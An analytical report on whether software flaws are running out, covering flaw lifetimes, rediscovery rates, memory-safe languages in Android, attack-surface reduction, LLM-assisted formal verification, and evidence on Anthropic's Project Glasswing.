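Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. The number of known flaws per line of code fell with almost every release of both programs. Some of this fall probably arose only because people had had less time to search the newer releases. They had had two decades to find flaws in OpenBSD's 1998 release, but only months to find them in its 2020 releases. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the latest releases may contain more flaws than they counted.

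### Familiarity and age

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the easiest flaws were found first and later ones took longer. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. They call this quiet period after a release the honeymoon.

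If flaws were found at a steady rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second in about half of releases, so 62% is a noticeable but moderate effect. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 700 releases suggests, because successive releases share code and the same flaw can be the first one found in several of them.

Of the first flaws found in new releases, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they were old mistakes that everyone had missed. Clark and colleagues infer that discovery depends heavily on how well attackers know a program, at least early in its life. An AI tool that can read a whole program on the day of its release would presumably shorten the time before the first flaw is found.

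If familiarity matters this much, the rate at which people find flaws is a poor measure of how many remain. Rescorla's rates could have stayed flat because researchers got better at searching as the number of remaining flaws shrank. Fewer people searching could explain OpenBSD's falling rate, even if the number of remaining flaws held steady.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long flaws survive, which is less affected by how many people are looking for them. They estimated when 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects were introduced, using each project's history, and checked the method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the browser Chrome is based on, to about seven in OpenSSL.

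The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve. With a mean of four years, the share that survives for t years is e^(−t/4), so half are gone after 2.8 years and 8% are still there after ten. Such a curve would appear if every flaw had the same chance of discovery each year, regardless of its age. That fits poorly with the idea that people find the easy flaws early and leave only hard ones behind. However, the data contain only flaws that somebody found, and those still hidden would lengthen the tail, perhaps by a lot.

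The other results are mixed. The average age of the flaws fixed each year has risen, partly because the code is getting older. Automated testing with random input is especially good at finding memory-related flaws, but it did not significantly shorten how long they lasted. However, faulty code disappears sooner than other code, and in some projects the gap is widening. Alexopoulos and colleagues see this widening as a possible sign of maturity.

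### How often two parties find the same flaw

Rediscovery is a more direct test, since independent searchers should often find the same flaws if there are few to find. In a mailing-list discussion of Rescorla's paper, a critic objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often flaws are independently rediscovered was an open question that had not been studied enough.

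Two estimates appeared in 2017. Lbath and colleagues cite Ablon and Bogart's figure of about 5.7% a year for flaws that their holders keep secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris arrived at a higher figure of 15% to 20% within a year, using public records of flaws in browsers and other widely used software. If the rates stay constant over time, they imply:

| Rediscovery rate | Within a 90-day private period | Within five years |
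|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 1.4% | 25% |
| 20% a year | 5% | 67% |

The two groups studied different flaws. People who keep flaws secret for later use prefer ones that others are unlikely to find, and they lose a flaw when somebody else reports it, so their collections end up with the flaws that are hardest to rediscover. If a second party finds such a flaw and also keeps it secret, nobody records the rediscovery, so 5.7% is probably too low. The public records cover software that many people search at once, often for rewards, and whose owners receive the duplicate reports.

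The difference is large enough to change the answer to Rescorla's question. With a 25% chance of rediscovery over five years, disclosure is worthwhile only if secret attacks do about three times as much damage as public ones. They need to do only half as much if the chance is 67%. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks multiply after disclosure, which suggests that public attacks often do more damage in total, although secret attackers tend to pick more valuable targets.

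AI tools could raise the rate at which attackers and defenders find the same flaws, because many finders use the same few models, give them similar instructions and point them at the same popular code. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws but today's tools can find only 200 of them. If each side finds 50 of those 200 at random, the expected overlap is 50 × 50 / 200 = 12.5, which is fifty times the 0.25 expected if they searched all 10,000. The flaws are effectively sparse for anyone using those tools. A better model might make another thousand findable, and attackers would again have plenty to choose from.

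This overlap helps defenders who fix flaws quickly and hurts those who take months. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks of each other in October 2026. Attackers tried to use it before the agreed disclosure date, so keeping it private had hidden it from users but not from the attackers.

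One such case does not show that rediscovery has become more common. At the 2017 rates, a second party would find between 0.7% and 2.5% of flaws within six weeks. October had nearly 17,000 new CVE records, so even at those rates we would expect more than a hundred pairs of discoveries. The PHP case had a third finder, which is rarer, but people heard about it because it was unusual. Other evidence that AI has raised the rate is mostly anecdotal, such as the duplicate reports that curl's maintainers receive.

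### Decade-old flaws in 2026

Earlier searching seems to have left many flaws in old code, since Lbath and colleagues found that better tools still turned up a lot of them. They counted reports of severe flaws that had been present for at least ten years. Depending on the software, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of these per month from July to October 2026 as in 2025. The increase appeared in the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases.

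Most of the increase in records of old flaws followed the general rise in CVE records. Finders are reporting far more flaws of every age, and the share of old flaws among records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

The evidence also covers a small part of all software. The age of the faulty code is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 to 3% of other records. The records where this age is known may come disproportionately from well-documented projects.

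Still, these flaws survived at least ten years, some of them in code that experts and automated tools had examined repeatedly. Their discovery is good evidence that finding few flaws in the past did not mean few were left. It is weaker evidence about how many are left now, because a new tool would produce the same initial burst of discoveries whether the supply of old flaws was finite or practically endless. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that the supply is running out in the code they could date, but a few months of data would be unlikely to show one while the number of searchers is still growing.

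### When the surge might end

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI tools have searched the existing code. Lbath and colleagues cite three such forecasts, including one by the security executive Jason Clinton, who wrote in October 2026 that things were "going to get a lot worse before they get better". On this view, people are now finding old mistakes that have accumulated. When few of these remain, the mistakes left to find will be in new code, and developers can catch many of them before release with the same tools.

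Lbath and colleagues turned the forecasts into a scenario. Records that credit an AI system with the discovery grew by a factor of 8.8 a year from July 2025 to September 2026. In the scenario, this growth slows, and the monthly number of records peaks around the time when the three practitioners expect the surge to end. The number then halves every 10 to 24 months, a range based partly on what happened after earlier methods such as code audits were introduced. A year after the peak, it would still be at 44% to 71% of its highest level. The scenario assumes both the peak and the decline, so it is not evidence for the forecasts.

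The opposing view is that defenders can never get ahead of attackers by fixing flaws one by one. Alex Gaynor stated it in the title of a July 2026 essay, "You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse". Rescorla describes an argument for it that is more than two decades old, theoretical work by Ross Anderson showing that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, who needs only one of them while the defender needs them all. In a program with 10,000 flaws, a defender who finds 1,000 does a hundred times as much work as an attacker who finds 10. On average, the defender will have fixed one of the attacker's 10, leaving nine that still work. To have even a 50% chance of fixing all ten, the defender would need to find about 93% of the flaws in the program.

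The sweep forecast could still hold if defenders missed some flaws. If they find nearly all the flaws that affordable tools can reach, an attacker with similar tools has little left to use. The CSO essay takes this middle position, predicting that AI will clear out the obvious flaws first and leave subtle ones that take more computing to find and are worth more to attackers. It does not settle how many flaws there are or whether AI will be able to find the obscure ones. If only the subtle flaws remained, defenders would be safe from ordinary criminals but not from intelligence agencies or anyone who gets a much better model first.

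### New code and new flaws

Programmers also keep adding flaws. A simple model shows how this limits what searching can achieve. Suppose programmers add 500 flaws a year to a body of software, and defenders find and fix a quarter of the flaws present at the start of each year. The number of flaws settles at the level where the two balance:

flaws left = flaws added per year / share removed per year = 500 / 0.25 = 2,000

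The number of flaws settles at the same level whether the software started with 3,000 or 30,000. If AI tools double the share removed to 50%, that level falls from 2,000 to 1,000. If AI-written code then triples the number added to 1,500, it rises to 3,000, which is higher than before AI. A surge of findings can therefore end while many flaws remain, because it ends once finders have removed the old excess and are finding flaws only as fast as new ones are added.

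The older studies give some idea of how many flaws new code adds. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 flaws came from code that developers added or changed after May 1998. The original code had 8.6 known flaws per million lines, while new code ranged from none in some releases to 33 per million lines in the release of late 1998. That release introduced security components, which probably attracted more searching. Shi and colleagues found similar variation over the following years and concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

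AI-written code could raise or lower the rate at which new flaws appear. According to the CSO essay, programs that AI writes on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models write insecure code and the people requesting it do not understand security. The essay adds that the models are improving and that flaw-finding tools can help train them to write better code. A program written for one user also gives outsiders less to study, so attackers may never see its flaws.

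Measurements are scarce. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Of these, 58% said their organisations were shipping code faster than security reviewers could keep up. AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their software according to 60%, while 16% said the opposite. The report's author runs a company that helped sponsor the survey. The answers describe working habits, not the number of flaws. Adding a component that already exists also spreads its flaws to more programs without creating new ones.

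Developers can reduce the inflow directly, for example by using memory-safe languages, which prevent some common kinds of mistake altogether. In the model above, halving the inflow does as much good in the long run as doubling the share of flaws that defenders remove each year.

### Data that would separate the forecasts

The monthly number of reports will not settle the question by itself. It could fall because flaws are running out, but also because researchers get bored, rewards dry up or overloaded maintainers stop accepting reports. The following measurements would be more informative:

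| Measurement | If the sweep is using up the supply | If flaws remain plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| The same model searches the same unchanged code again on the same budget | It finds far fewer new flaws each time | It keeps finding new flaws at a similar rate |
| A much better model searches code that an older one has swept | It finds few more | It finds many more |
| Independent teams compare what they found | They share a growing part of their findings | They share few findings |
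| Researchers date newly reported flaws | Most come from recent code | Decade-old ones keep appearing |

Comparing two teams' findings even gives an estimate of the number of flaws. Biologists use the same method to count fish by catching, marking and releasing some, and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two teams find A and B flaws and share M of them, then

estimated number of flaws = A × B / M

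Two teams that each find 50 flaws, 25 of them in common, would estimate a total of 100. But the method assumes that the searches are independent. In the earlier example, where the tools could reach only 200 of 10,000 flaws, the teams would share about 12.5 findings and estimate a total of 200. That estimate would be about right for the flaws current tools can find, but it would leave out the other 9,800. Teams using different models and methods would get a better estimate, and repeating the exercise with a newer model would show how much the older ones had missed.

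Ozment and Schechter suggested in 2006 that the cost of finding a flaw might be a better measure of security than the number of reports. They had no good way to measure it because nobody recorded how many hours people spent searching. When AI tools do the searching, the computing bill provides a record. But the cost per finding also falls when models get cheaper, so researchers would have to keep the model and its price fixed to see whether flaws are getting harder to find. They would also need to know about searches that found nothing. Lbath and colleagues ask finders to publish how many targets and reports each result is based on, and ask for CVE records to name the tool that found the flaw. If the records also gave the release in which each flaw first appeared, researchers could track the age of flaws outside the Linux kernel in far more than 2 to 3% of cases.

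## The record of removing whole classes of flaws

Developers can find and fix flaws one at a time. They can also change how they build software so that a whole kind of flaw cannot occur or does little harm. For example, the Larkzip team could add the missing check on the length of file names, but that would fix only one flaw, and a programmer who later forgot a different check would create another. If the team moved to a programming language that checks every length automatically, a forgotten check would do much less harm.

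### Memory-safety bugs in Android

The Larkzip flaw is a memory-safety bug. A program stores its data in numbered slots of memory, and in the languages C and C++ the programmer has to make sure the data stays within the slots reserved for it. If Larkzip reserves 256 slots for a file name and the name has 300 characters, the last 44 overwrite whatever is stored next. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can take control of the program. Another common memory-safety bug is using memory after the program has given it up.

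Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent nearly all of these mistakes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that could use memory after giving it up. The finished program checks lengths as it runs, so a Rust version of Larkzip would stop with an error at the overlong name. An attacker could still crash the program but could not take over the server.

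In 2019, 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, Google's operating system for phones, were memory-safety bugs. Google (2024) puts the industry norm at 70% and describes these bugs as more severe than others and more likely to attract attackers. Google had tried prompt patching, defences that make exploits harder to write, and automated testing. These all helped, but they brought recurring costs and did not stop programmers from adding new bugs. Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages. It changed most of the old C and C++ code only to fix bugs, and worked on making old and new code run together.

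The share of memory-safety bugs fell to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% in 2025. A share can fall just because other flaws become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety bugs for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had counted by September. The last column is calculated from the other two.

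| Year | Memory-safety share | Memory-safety bugs | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 | About 70 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 | About 114 |

Memory-safety bugs fell by more than 80% and the total roughly halved, while other vulnerabilities rose by about 60%. Google assumed in its simulations that a codebase like Android's doubles every six years. At that rate, the code would have grown by about 78% over those five years, so the other vulnerabilities probably grew somewhat more slowly than the code.

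### Why the old code could stay

Old code has fewer flaws left per line than new code, because people have had longer to find and fix them. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that this decline follows an exponential curve in open-source projects, with flaws lasting about four years on average. Google observed an average of 2.5 years in Android and Chromium, so the share of flaws left after t years is e^(−t/2.5). Suppose a million lines of new C++ contain 1,000 memory-safety bugs, roughly the density that Vander Stoep reports for Google's C and C++ code.

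| Age of the code | Bugs left if they last 2.5 years on average | Bugs left if they last 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 years | 368 | 535 |
| 5 years | 135 | 287 |
| 10 years | 18 | 82 |

Rewriting a million lines of ten-year-old code in Rust removes between 18 and 82 bugs, while writing a million new lines in Rust avoids nearly all of the 1,000 bugs they would otherwise have contained. Rewriting all of its old code would have cost Google far more than using Rust only for new code, with little added benefit.

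The curve also provides a rough check on Android's record. If programmers had stopped adding memory-safety bugs in 2019, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to between 30 and 64 by 2024. The projected count for 2024 is 36, near the bottom of that range, even though Android's developers were still adding C++. Google suggests that its parallel work on making the old code safer helped.

The curve looks less reliable now than it did in 2024. It leaves out flaws that nobody had found, and the surge of decade-old flaws discovered in 2026 suggests that old code contains more flaws than the curve implies. The Android figures end before that surge. Leaving old code alone made sense against the attackers of 2019, but it is riskier now that AI tools can search old code well.

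### How safe the new code has been

Google (2022) reported that about 21% of the new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust. Android then contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust, and nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in them. By late 2025 there were about 5 million lines and one near miss, a bug in the image-handling component CrabbyAVIF that the team fixed before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have turned an attack into a crash, because it leaves guarded gaps next to the large blocks of memory it gives to programs.

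One bug in 5 million lines is 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on a single bug is very uncertain, but even the top of the usual 95% range is only about 1.1 per million. A bigger problem is that people have searched the old code for much longer, so the true gap may be smaller, though it would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion.

About 4% of Android's 5 million lines of Rust are in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check, such as accessing hardware directly. If those blocks were as buggy as C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety bugs. The single near miss suggests they contain far fewer, perhaps because reviewers know exactly where to look.

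Rust also seems to have saved developers time. Vander Stoep found that changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than similar-sized changes in C++, and that developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though the tasks may still differ. The time saved probably helped Rust to spread, because a safety measure that slows developers down needs constant enforcement.

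### Limiting what a flaw can do

Chrome's developers took a different approach with Site Isolation, which they described in 2019. A browser may have an attacker's page and a bank's page open at the same time. Browsers don't allow one site to read another's data, but Chrome used to run pages from different sites in the same process (a running program with its own memory), so a bug in the browser's checks could expose the bank's data. Site Isolation gives each site a separate process. The operating system prevents processes from reading each other's memory, so even if the attacker's page gets past the browser's checks, the bank's data is not in the attacker's process.

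Lbath and colleagues report that Site Isolation covers 94 Chrome bugs, reported from 2014 to 2018, that let one site bypass the barrier separating it from another. Reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months. The numbers are small. If the two counts cover equal periods, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 3% of the time. Researchers may also have lost interest in bugs that were no longer useful to attackers, although that would be a sign that the defence worked.

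Another approach is to reduce the attack surface, the part of a program that an attacker can reach. The kernel, the core of an operating system, includes code for many devices and features, but each machine uses only some of them. In a 2013 study cited by Lbath and colleagues, Linux kernels built with only what a particular machine needed had 50 to 85% less attack surface.

In a 2026 project, Anthropic had its Claude models look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that fixing even a critical vulnerability gives no information about the ones that remain, whereas cutting off code makes unknown flaws harder to reach. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*, reports a finding in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers.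 Anyone could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code without logging in, even if the administrator had turned that method off. OpenSSH's maintainers moved the check earlier, and Claude then found two gaps in the new arrangement. Lbath and colleagues put the total reduction at a fifth of the OpenSSH code reachable before login.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake calling attack-surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works". It works best on code that already has fairly few flaws. If a kernel has ten exploitable flaws scattered at random, removing 85% of the reachable code still leaves an 80% chance that an attacker can reach at least one of them. With a single flaw, the chance is 15%. Reducing the attack surface therefore combines well with methods that remove flaws.

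### Proving that code is free of a class of flaws

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with a separate program checking each step of the proof. It used to take far more work than writing the program. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

Language models have cut that cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from tests that the projects already had for fuzzing, each of which feeds random input to one part of a library. For each test:

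1. The system combines the library and the test into one program.
2. It automatically generates the statement to prove, which is that this program never crashes or misuses memory.
3. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a proof checker called Rocq verifies it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that in a few weeks, Claude completed proofs that 239 fuzz tests would not crash and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and fuzzing would probably miss them. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and programs that do one thing at a time, and they rely on a mathematical model of the processor and Linux.

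Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that each proof covers only the way its test uses the library. They give the example of a library that returns data in pieces but limits each piece to the total size of the data rather than to what is left. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second request reads 16 bytes past the end. The test asks only once, so the proof is correct but the bug remains. For 29 libraries, they wrote broader tests that allow any legal sequence of requests, and released them as open challenges. Proofs for these tests are harder because they must cover sequences of any length.

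Where a proof does cover the code, the code seems to hold up well. *Keel*, a paper from November 2026, describes a verified component for the Linux kernel that checks proofs about small programs before the kernel runs them. *Keel* reports that the component never crashed or leaked memory when tested on about 64 million altered inputs, while the same inputs exposed at least five bugs in an unverified counterpart.

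Flaws can still get in where verified code meets unverified code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen over a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component. Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), published on Cryspen's site a week later, discusses the need to state exactly what a proof covers and assumes. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which verified systems failed mostly at their unverified interfaces.

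### Translating old code

If old C code is riskier than the curve implied, one obvious remedy is to have AI translate it into Rust. Lbath and colleagues found that language models had translated programs and libraries of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. Researchers are working on larger targets, including whole C++ projects in *Req2Rust* (2026) and the programs that run other programming languages in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026). But Android has 5 million lines of Rust, about a thousand times as many as a 5,000-line translation, and programmers wrote most of them for new features. A translation must also behave exactly like the original, including in undocumented ways that other programs depend on. Tests can catch some differences, and a proof of equivalence would catch more, but it requires someone to specify what counts as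 equivalent.

### What the successes had in common

Android's move to safe languages and Chrome's Site Isolation each dealt with a well-understood class of flaw. The developers could state a rule, such as "never read outside the memory you reserved", and have a machine enforce it even if they didn't know where the flaws were. Whether anyone could write such a rule for an AI model's behaviour is a separate question. Google also controlled both codebases, so it could decide what language new code would use or how the browser would divide its work. A volunteer project that depends on dozens of other people's components has much less control over such decisions.

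The Android change took six years, and in Google's simulation the move to safe languages in new code took ten. Tailoring a kernel is quicker because its builder can leave out features immediately, but the flaws in the remaining code stay.

None of these methods stops attackers from moving to other classes of flaw. More than 80% of Android vulnerabilities in 2025 were unrelated to memory safety. Many of the world's other flaws are logic bugs, where a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Claude's search of the 25 projects found 94 cases in which a combination of settings silently switched off a security control. One of these, which had existed for 21 years, let anyone connect to a server that was supposed to require certificates.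 Rewriting the server in Rust would not have fixed this, because the program did what its programmers had written.

### How strong the evidence is

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences by the quality of the evidence for them. The grades don't measure how much each defence helps.

| Grade | Evidence required | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Better security in large-scale use, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years, and not reported only by a seller of the defence | Memory-safe languages |
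| Moderate | Any measured result on real software, not reported only by a seller | Attack-surface reduction; separation such as Site Isolation; scanning one's own code; automatic updates; automated updates of components; AI-written patches with human review |
| Weak | Anything less | Formal verification with language models; automatic checking of patches; AI-based intrusion detection; several AI-written versions of a program; proof with each report; least privilege; isolating systems that get no updates; access controls on models |

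The only strong grade relies on Google's account of its own product. That account is more credible because Google used the defence and wasn't selling it, and because the trend lasted for years, but a similar result from another company would strengthen the case. Formal verification gets a weak grade mainly because the evidence is new and comes from the company that makes the model. Outsiders can check the published proofs, so the main doubt is how many real attacks they would prevent.

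Some other AI-based defences have weak results as well as weak evidence. In one scenario, an AI system for sorting security alerts missed at least 40% of those from real attacks. Another defence is to run several versions of a program, so that a flaw in one does not affect the rest. On a benchmark, three versions written by language models achieved only 43% of the gain that fully independent versions would have given, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

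Lbath and colleagues found no tests of how any of the 15 defences perform against attackers who use language models. This lack of testing probably matters least for memory-safe languages, because a better search tool cannot find bugs that the compiler has already prevented. It matters more for intrusion detection, where attackers can keep trying new ways to avoid detection.

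## Project Glasswing and the length of the defenders' head start

Moving a codebase to a safer language takes years, and even an ordinary fix can take months to reach users. An AI company can give defenders some of that time by letting them use a new model before attackers can. The defenders' head start is the time between when they first use a capability and when it becomes widely available to attackers.

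On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that can find software flaws and write working exploits with little human help, and withheld it from general release to give defenders a head start. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Anthropic itself, could use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of the programme by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, records that IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined, and that Anthropic extended access on 2 June to about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries.

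### The first results

The first update came on 22 May. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model found | 23,019 |
| High or critical by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
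| High or critical candidates that security firms or Anthropic checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real flaws of high or critical severity among those checked | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of these, patched | 75 (14%) |

Six independent firms did most of the checking, so the 90.6% figure is fairly good evidence that the reports were sound. The model was less reliable on severity, which it overestimated for about 31% of the real flaws. The 530 reports include about 175 unchecked flaws that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers at their request.

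Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in their 90-day period, some maintainers patch without an announcement, and the people who write the fixes were already overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also reported that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but so early in the programme, that average includes only the quickest fixes.

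The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is normal under coordinated disclosure, but outsiders therefore cannot check the figure of ten thousand. After five months, VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public ledger of findings with other records and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates don't show when each finding became public. VulnCheck still considers AI tools such as Claude very valuable for finding flaws.

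### How large the jump was

The length of the defenders' head start depends partly on how far the new model is ahead of the models everyone else has. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. It found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks after the Glasswing announcement, was 2 to 3 months ahead of the trend.

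Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit for a flaw that somebody else has found. The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

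Two projects show how much the number of flaws Mythos Preview finds depends on how thoroughly the code has already been searched. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. In curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model did get much better at writing exploits, but that its improvement at finding flaws was mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This is partly consistent with Schneier's claim that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws, but it doesn't support dismissing the model altogether, because attackers also need exploits.

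### Comparing firms with and without access

Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms with access to Mythos Preview with the change at firms without it, to avoid crediting the model with changes that affected every firm in 2026. The treated group is the 12 launch partners and IBM. The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms have barred from all its models since September 2025. The data cover the six months before the launch and the six months after.

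| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with access: vulnerabilities per firm per month | 29 | 116 | 4.0 times |
| Chinese firms: vulnerabilities per month, all firms together | 157 | 193 | 1.2 times |

If the firms with access would otherwise have grown by the same factor as the Chinese firms, then access multiplied their disclosures by about 4.0 / 1.2, or a little over 3. Mosk's main estimate is lower because it gives each firm equal weight, and the largest firms grew the most. It comes from the equation

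log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is the number of vulnerabilities a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between firms, and the month effect absorbs changes common to all of them. The estimate of β is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, which means an increase of about 120%.

The method works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Nobody can test this directly, but Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups in the months before the partners had the model. Mosk also found no effect at a pretend launch date one year earlier. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms changed the result only slightly.

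The choice of comparison matters more. The percentages below are converted from Mosk's coefficients, except for the 90%, which Mosk gives directly.

| Comparison | Estimated increase in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | 90% |
| All Chinese firms, after allowing for access to the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
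| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% |
| All Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The 63% estimate is probably closer to the effect of Mythos Preview itself, because Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary models. The 40% estimate comes from firms that could use public American models, but it covers only the first two months and its statistical significance is borderline. Access seems to have raised disclosures in every comparison, though perhaps by half the headline figure.

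The firms' own teams account for only about a third of the total increase in credited finds. Their finds rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32, which is the most direct sign of Mythos Preview's effect. Reports from outsiders, who did not have the model, tripled over the same period. Most of the additional reports came from people with no credits in 2024, some of whom were presumably using public AI tools.

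Established outside researchers, by contrast, shifted away from the Glasswing firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and estimated that, after the launch, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the decline may continue a trend that began in 2025. If vendors with the best models push outsiders towards neglected software, users of that software also benefit.

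The increase included serious flaws, with high-impact vulnerabilities rising about two and a half times. The number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as the number that a crash reveals. The firms were not clearing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change.

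### Whether fixing kept up

Mosk detected no slowdown in fixing flaws. For flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to vendors, the Glasswing firms became no slower relative to other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass other people's fixes on to users.

Both measures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than ten thousand severe flaws in about a month, while the estimated increase in disclosures is about 36 per firm per month, or 470 for all 13 firms. At that rate, publishing ten thousand would take around 21 months. The comparison is loose, since about 50 partners contributed to the ten thousand and flaws in a company's internal systems may never get a CVE record. Still, a large undisclosed backlog could exist without appearing in Mosk's data, which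 also don't cover when users installed the fixes.

The comparison is also limited because Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which are among the world's largest software producers, whereas router makers such as Tenda and TOTOLINK account for much of the Chinese group. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers can publish. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April 2026, the Chinese count would have fallen, making the effect of access look too large. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, and the share that independent organisations published barely moved. However, no check of public records could detect flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

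### What happened to attacks

The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. However, the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms. The share can fall just because firms disclose more vulnerabilities, even if attackers exploit as many as before. The table illustrates this using Mosk's averages, with disclosures rising by two thirds.

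| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the 13 firms disclose in a month | 380 | 630 |
| Of these, exploited within three months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Share exploited | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Attackers exploit as many flaws as before, but the share exploited falls by 40% because defenders have added to the total several hundred flaws that nobody was attacking. A hospital that uses the software is no safer from the 6.5 attacks, although it may be safer from attacks that would have come later.

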